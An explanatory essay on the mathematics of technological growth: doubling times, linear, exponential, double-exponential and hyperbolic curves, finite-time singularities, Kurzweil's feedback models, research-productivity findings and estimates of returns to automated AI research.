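# Is Technological Progress Accelerating Linearly or Exponentially? Growth Curves, Shrinking Doubling Times and What Follows from Them

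## Growth rates, doubling times and the question in dispute

People who study technological progress usually track a single measure over many years, such as the calculations per second that $1,000 buys or the cost of sequencing a human genome. Many of these measures improve by roughly the same percentage every year. This is exponential growth, and its doubling time is fixed, so a measure that doubles every two years now also doubled every two years a generation ago. The doubling times of a few measures appear to have shortened, which means that their percentage growth rates have risen.

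How technological progress accelerates is in dispute. The growth rate may rise by equal steps, by equal factors, or so steeply that the formula gives an infinite value on a definite date. It may also stay constant for decades and then jump. Popular writing tends to reduce these possibilities to whether technology accelerates linearly or exponentially, and people who argue about that are often talking about different quantities.

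### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount every year. It grows exponentially when the yearly gain is proportional to the quantity itself. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (2018), gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% a year. The interest grows with the balance, which doubles in about 70 years. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23. Computers improved much faster. Felten uses the common version of Moore's law, a rule of thumb that their speed and capacity double every 18 months, or grow 60% a year. Over fifty years, that makes 33 doublings, or roughly a ten-billion-fold increase.

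The growth rate is the proportional increase per unit of time. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. If the growth rate is measured in doublings per year, it is the reciprocal of the doubling time in years, so a doubling time of 18 months is two-thirds of a doubling per year. Annual growth of r (0.03 for 3%) is log₂(1 + r) doublings per year, which is about 0.04 for Felten's 3% economy. For a quantity C that changes smoothly, the growth rate is C′/C (the slope divided by the level), and the doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the growth rate.

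Doubling time is calculated at the current growth rate. If that rate is rising, a technology with a doubling time of two years today will complete its next doubling in slightly less than two years.

Reports on AI use the same conversions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tracks their time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's older estimate was that this horizon doubled every seven months. The 2026 forum post *METR Time Horizons* converts that to growth of about 3.3 times a year, or 1.7 doublings.

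Doubling times are also easier to think with. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, but *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) found that the error was much smaller when the growth was described by its doubling time instead of its growth rate. Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to help much. In the epidemic experiment in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83% of the participants who saw growth rates expected other people to underestimate the number of cases, yet as a group they underestimated it too.

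On an ordinary chart, exponential growth stays near the bottom for a long time and then rises steeply, and one such curve looks much like another. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as the distance from 100 to 1,000. A quantity that doubles every two years rises by the same height every two years on this scale. Constant-rate growth, meaning exponential growth with a fixed doubling time, therefore appears as a straight line. The slope shows relative change, as *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* notes, so a steeper line means a higher growth rate. If the line bends upward, growth is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate is rising and the doubling time is shrinking.

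### Three meanings of "the rate of acceleration"

In everyday speech, something accelerates when it speeds up. With technology, "faster" can refer to the amount gained each year, to the growth rate, or to the way the growth rate changes. The four imaginary technologies below each start at 1 and reach 2 after a year.

| Type of growth | Level, years 0 to 4 | Gain in each year | Growth rate (doublings in each year) | Change in growth rate |
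|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.58, 0.42, 0.32 | −0.42, −0.17, −0.09 |
| Constant-rate | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Linearly rising rate | 1, 2, 8, 64, 1,024 | 1, 6, 56, 960 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | +1, +1, +1 |
| Exponentially rising rate | 1, 2, 8, 128, 32,768 | 1, 6, 120, 32,640 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | +1, +2, +4 |

The constant-rate technology accelerates exponentially if we measure its yearly gains, which double each year, but doesn't accelerate at all if we measure its growth rate, which stays at one doubling a year. Both descriptions are correct, so people can disagree about whether it is accelerating simply because they use different measures.

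When the growth rate rises linearly, the answer to "linear or exponential?" depends even more on which quantity is measured. If the rate goes from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 in successive years, the gains grow faster than any exponential, the rate grows linearly, and the change in the rate stays constant at 1 per year.

The dispute concerns the last column. If a technology's growth rate is rising, it could rise by the same amount each year, which is a linear rise (some writers call this "quadratic exponential" growth). Or it could rise by the same factor each year, which is an exponential rise, better known as "double exponential" growth. Both are superexponential, so both bend upward on a logarithmic chart.

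### Kurzweil's claim

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known answer in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He plotted the instructions per second that $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He expected a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the points curved upward. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote the essay. The growth rate therefore rose from a third of a doubling per year to a half, and then to one.

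Kurzweil concluded that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially. He had made the same claim in a talk in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), and he repeated it with the same three doubling times in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. This second exponential is slow, since the formula Kurzweil fitted to the machines multiplies the growth rate by 3.4 per century, which doubles it about every 57 years.

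Elsewhere in the 2001 essay, Kurzweil gives a much shorter doubling time. He writes that the "rate of progress" doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. Ten years at twice today's rate, ten more at four times, and so on through ten decades, add up to 20,460 years. In this sum the amount of progress per year doubles every decade, which can happen even when the growth rate is constant. Kurzweil adds in a parenthesis that the acceleration is growing too, but the calculation doesn't include this. The essay therefore uses "rate" for two quantities that grow exponentially, the yearly gain and the growth rate, and only an increase in the growth rate makes doubling times shrink.

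Kurzweil's description has also changed. In a 2024 Science Friday radio interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he described computing power per dollar since 1939 as "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". That means growth at a constant rate, whereas in the 2001 essay he described the doubling time as falling from three years to one over that period. Carroll (2014), in *What is the Pace of Technological Change?*, had already interpreted the data similarly, as growth at two constant rates with a break at ENIAC, the early programmable computer of the 1940s.

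### How the levels get mixed up

In October 2005 the economist Arnold Kling presented Kurzweil's idea on the blog EconLog. Kling reasoned that if the rate of innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth might too, rising exponentially from 3.5% a year in the decade ending in 2005 to 7% in the next and 14% in the one after. The doubling time of output per hour would fall from 20 years to 10 and then to about 5.

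The comments, which Econlib (2005) preserves, soon became confused. A reader named Tom asked whether a doubling every decade wasn't "also a linear trend". Mark Horn correctly answered that it was exponential, and wrote out 1, 2, 4, 8 next to 1, 2, 3, 4, but he didn't specify what was doubling. Ivan Kirigin pointed out that the rate was doubling, "not the state". He then posted a table in which the increase per decade doubles (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32) and the total runs 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63. That total itself roughly doubles each decade, so its growth rate settles near 7% a year instead of doubling as Kirigin had described. Kling's growth rate was to pass 7% and continue rising to 14%.

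Tom then asked a better question: if productivity grew 1.6% a year in the past, and a forecaster assumes 1.6% for the next thirty years, is that linear or exponential thinking? Kling's essay had presented such a forecast as an example of what Kurzweil calls "intuitive linear" thinking. But growth of 1.6% a year compounds, doubling output per hour in about 44 years. In the forecast, output per hour rises exponentially and its growth rate stays constant, so neither rises linearly. Late in the thread, Dave Milovich correctly called Kling's version of exponential growth "doubly exponential", and guessed that figures for world output would give it little support.

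Barkley Rosser raised a different objection in the same thread. The pace of innovation, counted by patents for example, might double without a comparable effect on productivity, because research may bring diminishing returns. The answer to "linear or exponential?" depends on what one counts, as well as on which column of the table one uses. Felten gives an example from computer chess, where computing power grew exponentially over more than thirty years while the ratings of the best programs rose in a nearly straight line. The contrast is smaller than it looks because the rating scale is logarithmic. Every 100 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in those odds.

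Similar confusion appears in published research. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) defines superexponential growth as growth with a positive third derivative, meaning that its acceleration is increasing. Ordinary exponential growth also meets this definition: if C = e^(kt), the third derivative is k³e^(kt), which is positive for any positive k. Felten's savings account at 1% would therefore count as superexponential. Orban concedes that a positive third derivative is not enough to make doubling times shrink, but in the next paragraph presents shrinking doubling times as its direct consequence. An older web page by Orban draws a sounder contrast between 2^x, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and 2^(2^x), which curves upward on the same chart.

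Some of the disagreement remains even when the terms are clearly defined. Felten, who understands what superexponential growth is, wrote that almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows that way. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in a comment on the post, saying that the human population's growth rate had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then to 0.1% and then to 1%. Those figures do imply a shrinking doubling time, but they have no dates, so we can't tell from them whether the growth rate rose linearly, exponentially or in some other way.

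### Whether the curve matters

The exact curve that a shrinking doubling time follows matters most for long forecasts. An engineer or a regulator who knows that the next doubling will take less time than the last has a reason to revise plans sooner, whichever curve it follows. The two superexponential technologies in the table are both at 8 after two years. After three years they differ by a factor of two, which a noisy measurement might miss, but by the fourth year the level of one is 32 times that of the other.

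METR (2026) warned that the AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when human-level AI will arrive, is highly sensitive to how superexponential the growth of time horizons will be, and that there is little data on this.

The 2023 forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* gives a starker comparison for computing power per dollar. It roughly estimates a tenfold improvement by 2030 under constant-rate growth and a thousandfold improvement if Kurzweil's curve continues. These estimates differ both in how fast computing is improving now and in whether that rate will increase. Tenfold in seven years implies a doubling time of about 2.1 years, whereas the post puts the current doubling time on Kurzweil's curve at 0.93 years. At a constant doubling time of 0.93 years, computing power per dollar would improve about 180-fold by 2030. Much of the gap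 therefore comes from the disagreement about the current rate.

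## Four growth curves and how each shortens the doubling time

Suppose a technology's doubling time is 12 months at year 0 and 6 months at year 2. Its growth rate has risen from one doubling per year to two, so it wasn't constant. These two measurements are consistent with a growth rate that rises linearly, one that rises exponentially, or hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time falls linearly to zero.

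In the formulas below, t is the time in years, D is the growth rate in doublings per year, and n is the number of doublings since year 0. The doubling time is 1/D years, or 12/D months, and the level is 2^n times the starting level.

Under constant-rate growth, D never changes. If D stays at 1, then n = t, the level is 2^t times the starting level, and every doubling takes 12 months.

With a linearly rising rate, D rises by the same amount each year. If it goes from 1 to 2 in two years, it rises by 1/2 each year, so D = 1 + t/2. Adding up the doublings gives n = t + t²/4. The t² term explains the name "quadratic exponential", which Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019) use in *Discovering a Regularity*, their study of eight centuries of small arms. They also define a "cubic exponential", whose growth rate rises with the square of time.

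When the growth rate D rises exponentially, it grows by the same factor each year. Here that factor is about 1.41, so D doubles every two years and D = 2^(t/2). The number of doublings is then n = 2.89 × (2^(t/2) − 1). The curve is called "double exponential" because the exponent n in 2^n itself contains an exponential.

In the example of hyperbolic growth, the doubling time is 1 − t/4 years, so it shrinks by three months every year and reaches zero at year 4. The growth rate is D = 1/(1 − t/4) doublings per year, and the level is (1 − t/4)^(−2.77) times the starting level, a formula that divides by zero at year 4. Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate is proportional to a positive power of the level. In the simplest case, it is proportional to the level itself. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (Nielsen, 2017) describes a population in which each person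 adds equally to the growth rate, so doubling the population doubles its growth rate. In the example above, the dependence is weaker, and the growth rate doubles each time the level rises 6.8-fold. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) uses a formula with an adjustable exponent that covers both cases.

The table gives the doubling time in months on each curve.

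| Curve | Doublings per year (D) | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-rate | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Linearly rising rate | 1 + t/2 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Exponentially rising rate | 2^(t/2) | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 − t/4) | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Between year 0 and year 2, the doubling times on the three accelerating curves never differ by much more than a month. At year 1 the hyperbolic curve has the longest doubling time of the three, because most of its acceleration comes late. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, similarly call hyperbolic growth deceptive because it can be slower than exponential growth for most of its course and overtake it only near the end.

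After year 2 the curves separate quickly. By year 10 the doubling time would be two months with a linearly rising rate and 11 days with an exponentially rising one. The hyperbolic formula has no meaningful value by then.

### Curves that look the same for a while

A piecewise exponential also fits the two measurements. Suppose the growth rate is one doubling per year until year 1, then jumps to two. The doubling time is 12 months until year 1 and 6 months from then on, which matches the measurements at year 0 and year 2. The technology completes three doublings in those two years, as it would with a linearly rising rate.

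With enough breaks, a piecewise exponential can follow any of the accelerating curves as closely as one likes, which makes it a poor basis for forecasts. Nagy and colleagues point out that anyone who allows two trends has no reason to assume that a third won't begin later. It is also possible to see a break in a curve that has none. On an ordinary chart, a smooth hyperbola looks like a long stagnation followed by an explosion, and Nielsen argues that demographers and economists have wrongly explained the two parts by different mechanisms. The reciprocal of the simplest hyperbola is a straight line, with no point where one period could end and another begin.

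An S-curve rises steeply and then levels off at a ceiling. The standard version is the logistic curve, which has a growth rate of k(1 − C/K), where C is the level, K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate far below the ceiling. Sornette and Cauwels give the example of sheep on an island, which multiply exponentially until food runs short, as happened after settlers brought sheep to Tasmania around 1800. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99% of k, so the curve is very hard to distinguish from constant-rate growth. At half the ceiling, the growth rate is half of k.

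The growth rate on a logistic curve always falls, so the doubling time lengthens from the start. For an S-curve to begin with accelerating growth, its growth rate must rise at first. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of AI systems that help to build better AI systems, Ord (2026) constructs such a curve by subtracting a damping term from a formula for accelerating growth. The term is tiny at first and dominates later, so a technology could follow a hyperbola over many orders of magnitude and still level off. Ord also describes a path on which the growth rate climbs from one steady value to a much higher one before the curve levels off. This path is a smoothed piecewise exponential, and its doubling time shrinks only during the transition between the two rates.

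Which of these curves best fits AI progress is still unsettled. METR describes its time-horizon measurements with an exponential, while *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves to the same measurements.

### Counting doublings instead of years

A shrinking doubling time can lead to infinitely many doublings before a definite date. Sornette and Cauwels show this with a population of two that initially grows 2% a year and whose growth rate doubles at every doubling. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, the second 17.33 and the third 8.66. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to 69.3 years, at which point the population reaches infinity. They compare the sum with Zeno's paradox of the arrow, which must repeatedly cover half the remaining distance and still reaches its target.

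This happens because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Any fixed fraction below one, not just a half, gives a finite total. If the doubling times shrink more slowly than that, the total may have no limit, even though the individual times still approach zero.

To find out which of these happens on each curve, it helps to express the doubling time in terms of the doublings already completed:

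- With a linearly rising rate, D² = 1 + t + t²/4, which is 1 + n. The doubling time is therefore 1/√(1 + n) years.
- With an exponentially rising rate, the formula for n rearranges to D = 1 + 0.35n, so the doubling time is 1/(1 + 0.35n) years.
- On the hyperbolic curve, n = −4 ln(1 − t/4), so the doubling time is e^(−n/4) years.

All three expressions approach zero as n increases. The time a technology needs for a given number of doublings is roughly the sum of its successive doubling times. This sum is slightly too large, because the doubling time shrinks during each doubling. On the hyperbolic curve, the sum is 1 + 0.78 + 0.61 + 0.47 and so on, or about 4.5 years. Integrating over n, which is the same sum in infinitely small steps, gives exactly 4 years. The next table uses the integral.

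| Curve | Years for 10 doublings | Years for 100 | Years for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-rate | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Linearly rising rate | 4.6 | 18.1 | 61.3 |
| Exponentially rising rate | 4.3 | 10.3 | 16.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 3.7 | just under 4 | just under 4 |

When the rate rises linearly, n doublings take 2√(1 + n) − 2 years. Four times as many doublings take about twice as long, so the total time grows without limit.

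With an exponentially rising rate, the first n doublings take a total of 2.89 × ln(1 + 0.35n) years. This total also grows without limit, although very slowly. Going from 1,000 doublings to 2,000 takes about two years, going from 2,000 to 4,000 takes about another two, and so on. The technology therefore completes only a finite number of doublings by any given date.

On the hyperbolic curve, the first n doublings take a total of 4 × (1 − e^(−n/4)) years, which never exceeds 4. Each doubling takes 22% less time than the previous one, so the times form the same kind of series as in the population example. The hundredth doubling ends about two thousandths of a second before year 4.

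Growth therefore reaches a finite-time singularity only if the doubling time shrinks fast enough, as doublings accumulate, that all the doubling times add up to a finite total. A doubling time can shrink towards zero without meeting this condition.

### The test for a singularity

Ord states the test in a general form. Suppose that the slope of the curve depends only on the current level A, so that A′ = f(A). A small gain dA then takes dA/f(A) of time. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

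t* = ∫ dA/f(A).

If f is positive throughout, the curve reaches infinity at t* when the integral is finite and never reaches it when the integral is infinite. Measured in doublings, the integral is ∫ dn/D, the sum in the previous table.

An exponentially rising growth rate falls just short of producing a singularity. Its doubling time falls roughly as 1/n. If it fell as 1/n^1.01 instead, the doubling times would add up to a finite total and the curve would have a singularity. When growth is written as a function of the level A, f(A) = A log A gives a double exponential, while raising the logarithm to any power above one produces a singularity. The doubling time falls more slowly for the linearly rising rate, as 1/√n, and for the cubic exponential, as 1/n^(2/3), so both are further from a singularity.

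Some kinds of non-hyperbolic growth also have a singularity. The level eventually grows faster than any hyperbola if f(A) = A(log A)², and more slowly than every hyperbola if f(A) = e^A, but in both cases it reaches infinity on a definite date. A straight-line fall in the doubling time to zero is enough for a singularity, but other paths to zero can produce one too.

The idea that all superexponential growth ends in a singularity comes partly from a formula economists often use, A′ = kA^r, where r measures how strongly the current level speeds up further gains. Growth is exponential when r is 1 and hyperbolic when r is above 1, so within this family any rise in the growth rate leads to a singularity. Ord gives a simple counterexample from outside the family, a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the level follows roughly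 e^(0.05t²), with t in months. The growth rate rises linearly, and the level never reaches infinity.

Kurzweil made the same distinction, although he is closely associated with "the singularity". In a 2003 exchange with the writer Vernor Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Ord cites, he preferred A log A to the formulas with higher powers because it avoids an infinite value. He found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

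The integral treats improvement as continuous, but many technologies improve in steps, such as a new chip or a new model. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many steps fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so there can be no singularity. *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation* describes how a hyperbolic curve then turns into a double exponential, which continues indefinitely, once the doubling time has shrunk to about the length of one step. Until then the two curves are almost impossible to tell apart. The doubling time still falls towards zero on the double exponential, so Ord regards that fall as a sign of superexponential growth and not of a singularity.

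Since the integral runs to infinity, measurements over a limited period can't show whether it is finite. Slow growth at one level can be offset by faster growth at another. Anyone who predicts a singularity from a shrinking doubling time is therefore assuming that a particular formula will continue to hold.

### What an infinite value means

A finite-time singularity usually shows that a formula must fail before the date at which it reaches infinity. The formula can still be useful until it fails, and Ord compares it to an exponential that describes the early part of an S-curve well. But some measures can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. For example, the average time a machine runs between failures becomes infinite when the machine stops failing, while its reliability as a percentage only reaches 100%.

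METR's time horizon is a similar measure. An infinite horizon would mean that an AI system completes the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability, however long they are. The singularity would be a property of the measure, because the system could still have limited intelligence and do worse than people at other kinds of task.

The choice of scale matters more for superexponential growth than for singularities. If a level goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm, and Ord concludes that the test gives the same answer for both. But a level can grow superexponentially while its logarithm grows only exponentially. This happens when the growth rate rises exponentially, because the logarithm is proportional to the number of doublings, which settles into exponential growth with a doubling time of two years. Chess ratings raise the same problem.

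### The current doubling time and the next doubling

Nielsen objects to using doubling times for any of these accelerating curves. He argues that the term should apply only to exponential growth, where the doubling time is constant. On any other curve it changes over time, and he compares using it to calling a cuttlefish, which changes colour, a green animal. *On COVID-19 Modelling* similarly asks the media to explain, whenever they report a doubling time, that it makes sense only while an outbreak is growing exponentially.

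To illustrate the problem, Nielsen uses a hyperbola that resembles the growth of world population. If the level in year t is 1/(a − kt), the next doubling takes ½(a/k − t) years. With his values for a and k, the doubling time is 540 years in the year 1000, 490 years in 1100 and only 40 years in 2000. He accepts that the formula is correct but sees little use for it.

His objection is a good one against anyone who treats a doubling time as a forecast. But "doubling time" can mean either the current doubling time, calculated at today's growth rate, or the time the next doubling will actually take. The two are equal only when the growth rate is constant.

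The current doubling time is an established measure for growth rates that change. PRB's *Glossary of Demographic Terms* defines doubling time as the years a population would need to double "given the current rate of population growth", although these rates change all the time. *Exploring COVID-19 Daily Records of Diagnosed Cases and Fatalities* calculates a doubling time for each stretch of an epidemic by dividing ln 2 by the growth rate at that point. Similarly, a speedometer reading of 60 kilometres per hour is accurate even if the car is accelerating and will cover more than 60 kilometres in the next hour.

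Nielsen's formula gives the length of the next doubling. In the year 1000, the current doubling time on his curve is about 747 years, 39% longer than the 540 years the doubling really takes. The gap is 39% at every date on this type of hyperbola, so a forecast based on the current doubling time is always too late. On a logistic curve, such a forecast is too early. At half the ceiling, the current doubling time is twice its original value, but the next doubling never finishes because it would have to reach the ceiling, which the level only approaches.

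The distinction also affects the date of a singularity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates several meanings of doubling time in a model of AI that speeds up AI research. Its numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. With a current doubling time of 4.5 months, the first doubling takes 3.94 months and the formula reaches infinity after 16.65 months. If 4.5 months is instead the length of the first doubling, the singularity comes after 19 months, more than two months later.

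In another version of their model, improvements arrive at random times, and the average length of the first doubling depends on how large each improvement is. With the same underlying growth rate, it is 4.17 months if each improvement adds 5%. It is 14.95 months if each one is a tenfold jump, since the level doesn't change until the first jump arrives.

In the running example, the current doubling time is close to the time the next doubling actually takes. At year 0, when the current doubling time is 12 months, the next doubling takes 9.9 months with a linearly rising rate, 10.3 with an exponentially rising rate and 10.6 on the hyperbolic curve. At year 2, when the current doubling time is 6 months, the next doubling takes 5.7, 5.5 and 5.3 months respectively. Nielsen recommends forecasting from the growth rate over a long period instead of its value on a single date. The example gives him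 some support, because someone who knows both the current doubling time and how fast it is falling can estimate the next doubling to within a few weeks without knowing which curve is correct.

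## Why technology might speed up its own progress

The cause of a technology's acceleration might show which curve it is on, even though a measured doubling time can't. Most explanations involve feedback, in which better technology helps people make further improvements. Feedback shortens the doubling time only if it exceeds a certain strength, and if it is weak, growth can still slow down.

### Kurzweil's equations

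Kurzweil worked through several kinds of feedback in his 2005 appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The simplest version makes two assumptions:

- V = c₁W: computing power is proportional to knowledge.
- dW/dt = c₂V: the knowledge gained each year is proportional to computing power.

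Together they give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows exponentially at the constant relative rate c₁c₂. Computers that help design better computers therefore produce growth that is exponential but no faster.

Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative, because innovations such as better circuits, processor designs and algorithms tend to multiply one another's effects on computing power. He leaves this effect out of his equations and gets the acceleration from the resources N that the world spends on computing. These grow exponentially along with the economy, and the second assumption becomes dW/dt = c₂NV.

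The growth rate is now c₁c₂N, which is proportional to resources, so in this model whether it rises linearly or exponentially depends entirely on how resources grow. If resources double every two years, the growth rate also doubles every two years, so it rises exponentially. Kurzweil doesn't consider resources that grow linearly, but the same formula covers them. With N = N₀ + bt, the growth rate is c₁c₂(N₀ + bt), which rises by the same amount each year. The linearly rising rate in the earlier example, D = 1 + t/2, would need resources that increase each year by half their starting amount.

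Kurzweil's own data don't fit the model very well. His fitted curve doubles the growth rate about every 57 years, which under the model means that resources grew by only 1.2% a year. If spending on computing had kept pace with an economy growing 3% a year, the growth rate would have doubled every 23 years. Either resources grew very slowly, which is hard to believe of computing, or each unit of resources achieved less over time.

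The appendix also considers knowledge that feeds back more than proportionally:

dW/dt = W^a, with a > 1.

This is hyperbolic growth, so it ends in a singularity. If a = 2 and W starts at 1, then W = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 at t = 0.5 and 10 at t = 0.9, and goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Kurzweil rejects such formulas because a finite world seems unlikely to produce infinite knowledge, and because past trends matched a double exponential. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he later explained that his "singularity" refers to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside, not to a point of infinity.

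The objection from finite resources is weaker than it looks, because a double exponential would eventually pass any physical limit too. We can't infer from finite resources which formula describes growth before it reaches a limit.

Kurzweil's preferred formula has a milder form of feedback:

dW/dt = W + W ln W.

Kurzweil bases the second term on the value of a network. If each user's benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of users n, the network's total value grows as n log n. Bob Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet, had proposed n², which Kurzweil considers too high because a network that doubles in size doesn't become twice as valuable to each user. The choice matters because a W² term in place of W ln W would produce a singularity.

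The appendix gives the solution as W = exp(e^t), which is slightly wrong. Writing u for ln W turns the equation into du/dt = 1 + u. Its solution is u = Ce^t − 1, so

W = exp(Ce^t − 1),

where C depends on the starting level. The printed answer solves a simpler equation, dW/dt = W ln W. The slip doesn't affect Kurzweil's conclusion, because the growth rate in the correct solution is Ce^t, which still rises exponentially.

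### Ideas get harder to find

In Kurzweil's model with resources, 18 times the resources would mean 18 times the growth rate. The semiconductor industry provides an approximate test of this. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In a 2017 working paper with the same title, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chip density meanwhile grew at a steady 35% a year, compounded continuously, so it doubled every two years. If researchers had remained as productive as in 1971, the doubling time would have fallen to about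 six weeks. Instead, research productivity (the growth rate divided by the number of researchers) fell by an average of 6.8% a year.

The exact figure depends on which spending counts as chip research. For the whole industry, research productivity fell 8-fold on the most conservative measure and 26-fold on the broadest. The same pattern appears across the US economy, where research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has declined somewhat. A few exceptions suggest that ideas can become easier to find for a while. On one measure, research on cotton yields became more productive, and so did cancer research between 1975 and the mid-1980s, before its productivity fell.

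Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense, so it's not surprising that the next doubling takes many more people than the first did. In absolute terms, researchers have become much more productive. Based on the figures for 1971 to 2014, each researcher in 2014 added roughly 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year as one in 1971. Bloom and colleagues accept part of this point and suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. That is the relevant question for doubling times, which depend on percentage gains.

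Their results fit a standard equation from growth economics:

A′/A = αA^(−β)S.

A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, because each doubling of A divides research productivity by 2^β. If β is zero, the growth rate is proportional to resources, as Kurzweil assumed. If β is positive, the number of researchers must grow β times as fast as the technology to keep growth constant. For chips, the ratio of these two growth rates is about 7%/35%, so β is about 0.2, and each doubling of density needed about 14% more researchers. For the US economy, β is 3.4. Chip research became less productive so quickly because the industry went through so many doublings, even though each one made the next only slightly harder.

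Even a small β changes what extra resources can do:

| Resources for research | If ideas stay equally hard to find (β = 0) | If ideas get harder to find (β > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant-rate growth | Growth rate falls |
| Grow linearly | Linearly rising rate | Growth rate eventually falls |
| Grow exponentially | Exponentially rising rate | Growth rate settles at a constant |
| Grow with the technology itself | Hyperbolic growth | Depends on the strength of the feedback |

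Kurzweil used exponentially growing resources to explain his double exponential. But once ideas get harder to find, these resources only sustain a constant growth rate, which settles at the growth rate of resources divided by β.

But settling takes time, and the doubling time can shrink while it happens. Suppose the number of chip researchers, after growing 7% a year, had suddenly begun to grow 14% a year. The growth rate of chip density would have climbed from 35% towards 70%, reaching 63% after about 16 years. The doubling time would have shrunk steadily during those years, although nothing in the example makes chips improve themselves. This is the smoothed piecewise exponential that Ord described.

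### When automated research accelerates

Research effort can also grow because the technology does some of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a common form of the research equation:

A′ = δR^λA^(1−β).

R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is below 1 when people or machines working in parallel duplicate one another's work.

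Suppose that machines do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that each doubling of A multiplies the amount of research they can do by 2^η. Then R is proportional to A^η. Substituting this and dividing by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to

A^(λη − β).

Each doubling of the technology therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λη) through additional research and divides it by 2^β through increasing difficulty. The growth rate rises if **λη > β**, stays constant if the two are equal and falls if β is larger. For example, if λη is 0.5 and β is 0.4, each doubling raises the growth rate by 7% and shortens the doubling time by about the same percentage. If β is 0.6 instead, the doubling time lengthens by 7%.

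Economists often express the condition as a ratio, λη/β, called the returns to research, which is the number of times research capacity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the ratio is above one, each doubling of cumulative effort more than doubles capacity, so the next doubling of effort takes less time.

The equation for automated research has the same form as Kurzweil's dW/dt = W^a, with a = 1 + λη − β, so any acceleration is hyperbolic if the exponents never change. For the growth rate to rise linearly or exponentially instead, the feedback would have to weaken as the technology improves, or resources would have to grow for some other reason. The exponents probably change, so meeting the condition for acceleration today doesn't guarantee that growth will keep accelerating.

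### Whether AI research meets the condition

For AI, A usually stands for the efficiency of algorithms, meaning how little computing power they need for a given level of performance. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software improves with how fast the number of researchers grows. Software probably improves faster, which implies that returns are above one and that progress would accelerate once AI does the research.

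The estimates vary a lot by field. Tadepalli lists published figures of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. His own central estimate for AI is 1.07, barely above the threshold. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data are compatible with either strong acceleration or a marked slowdown.

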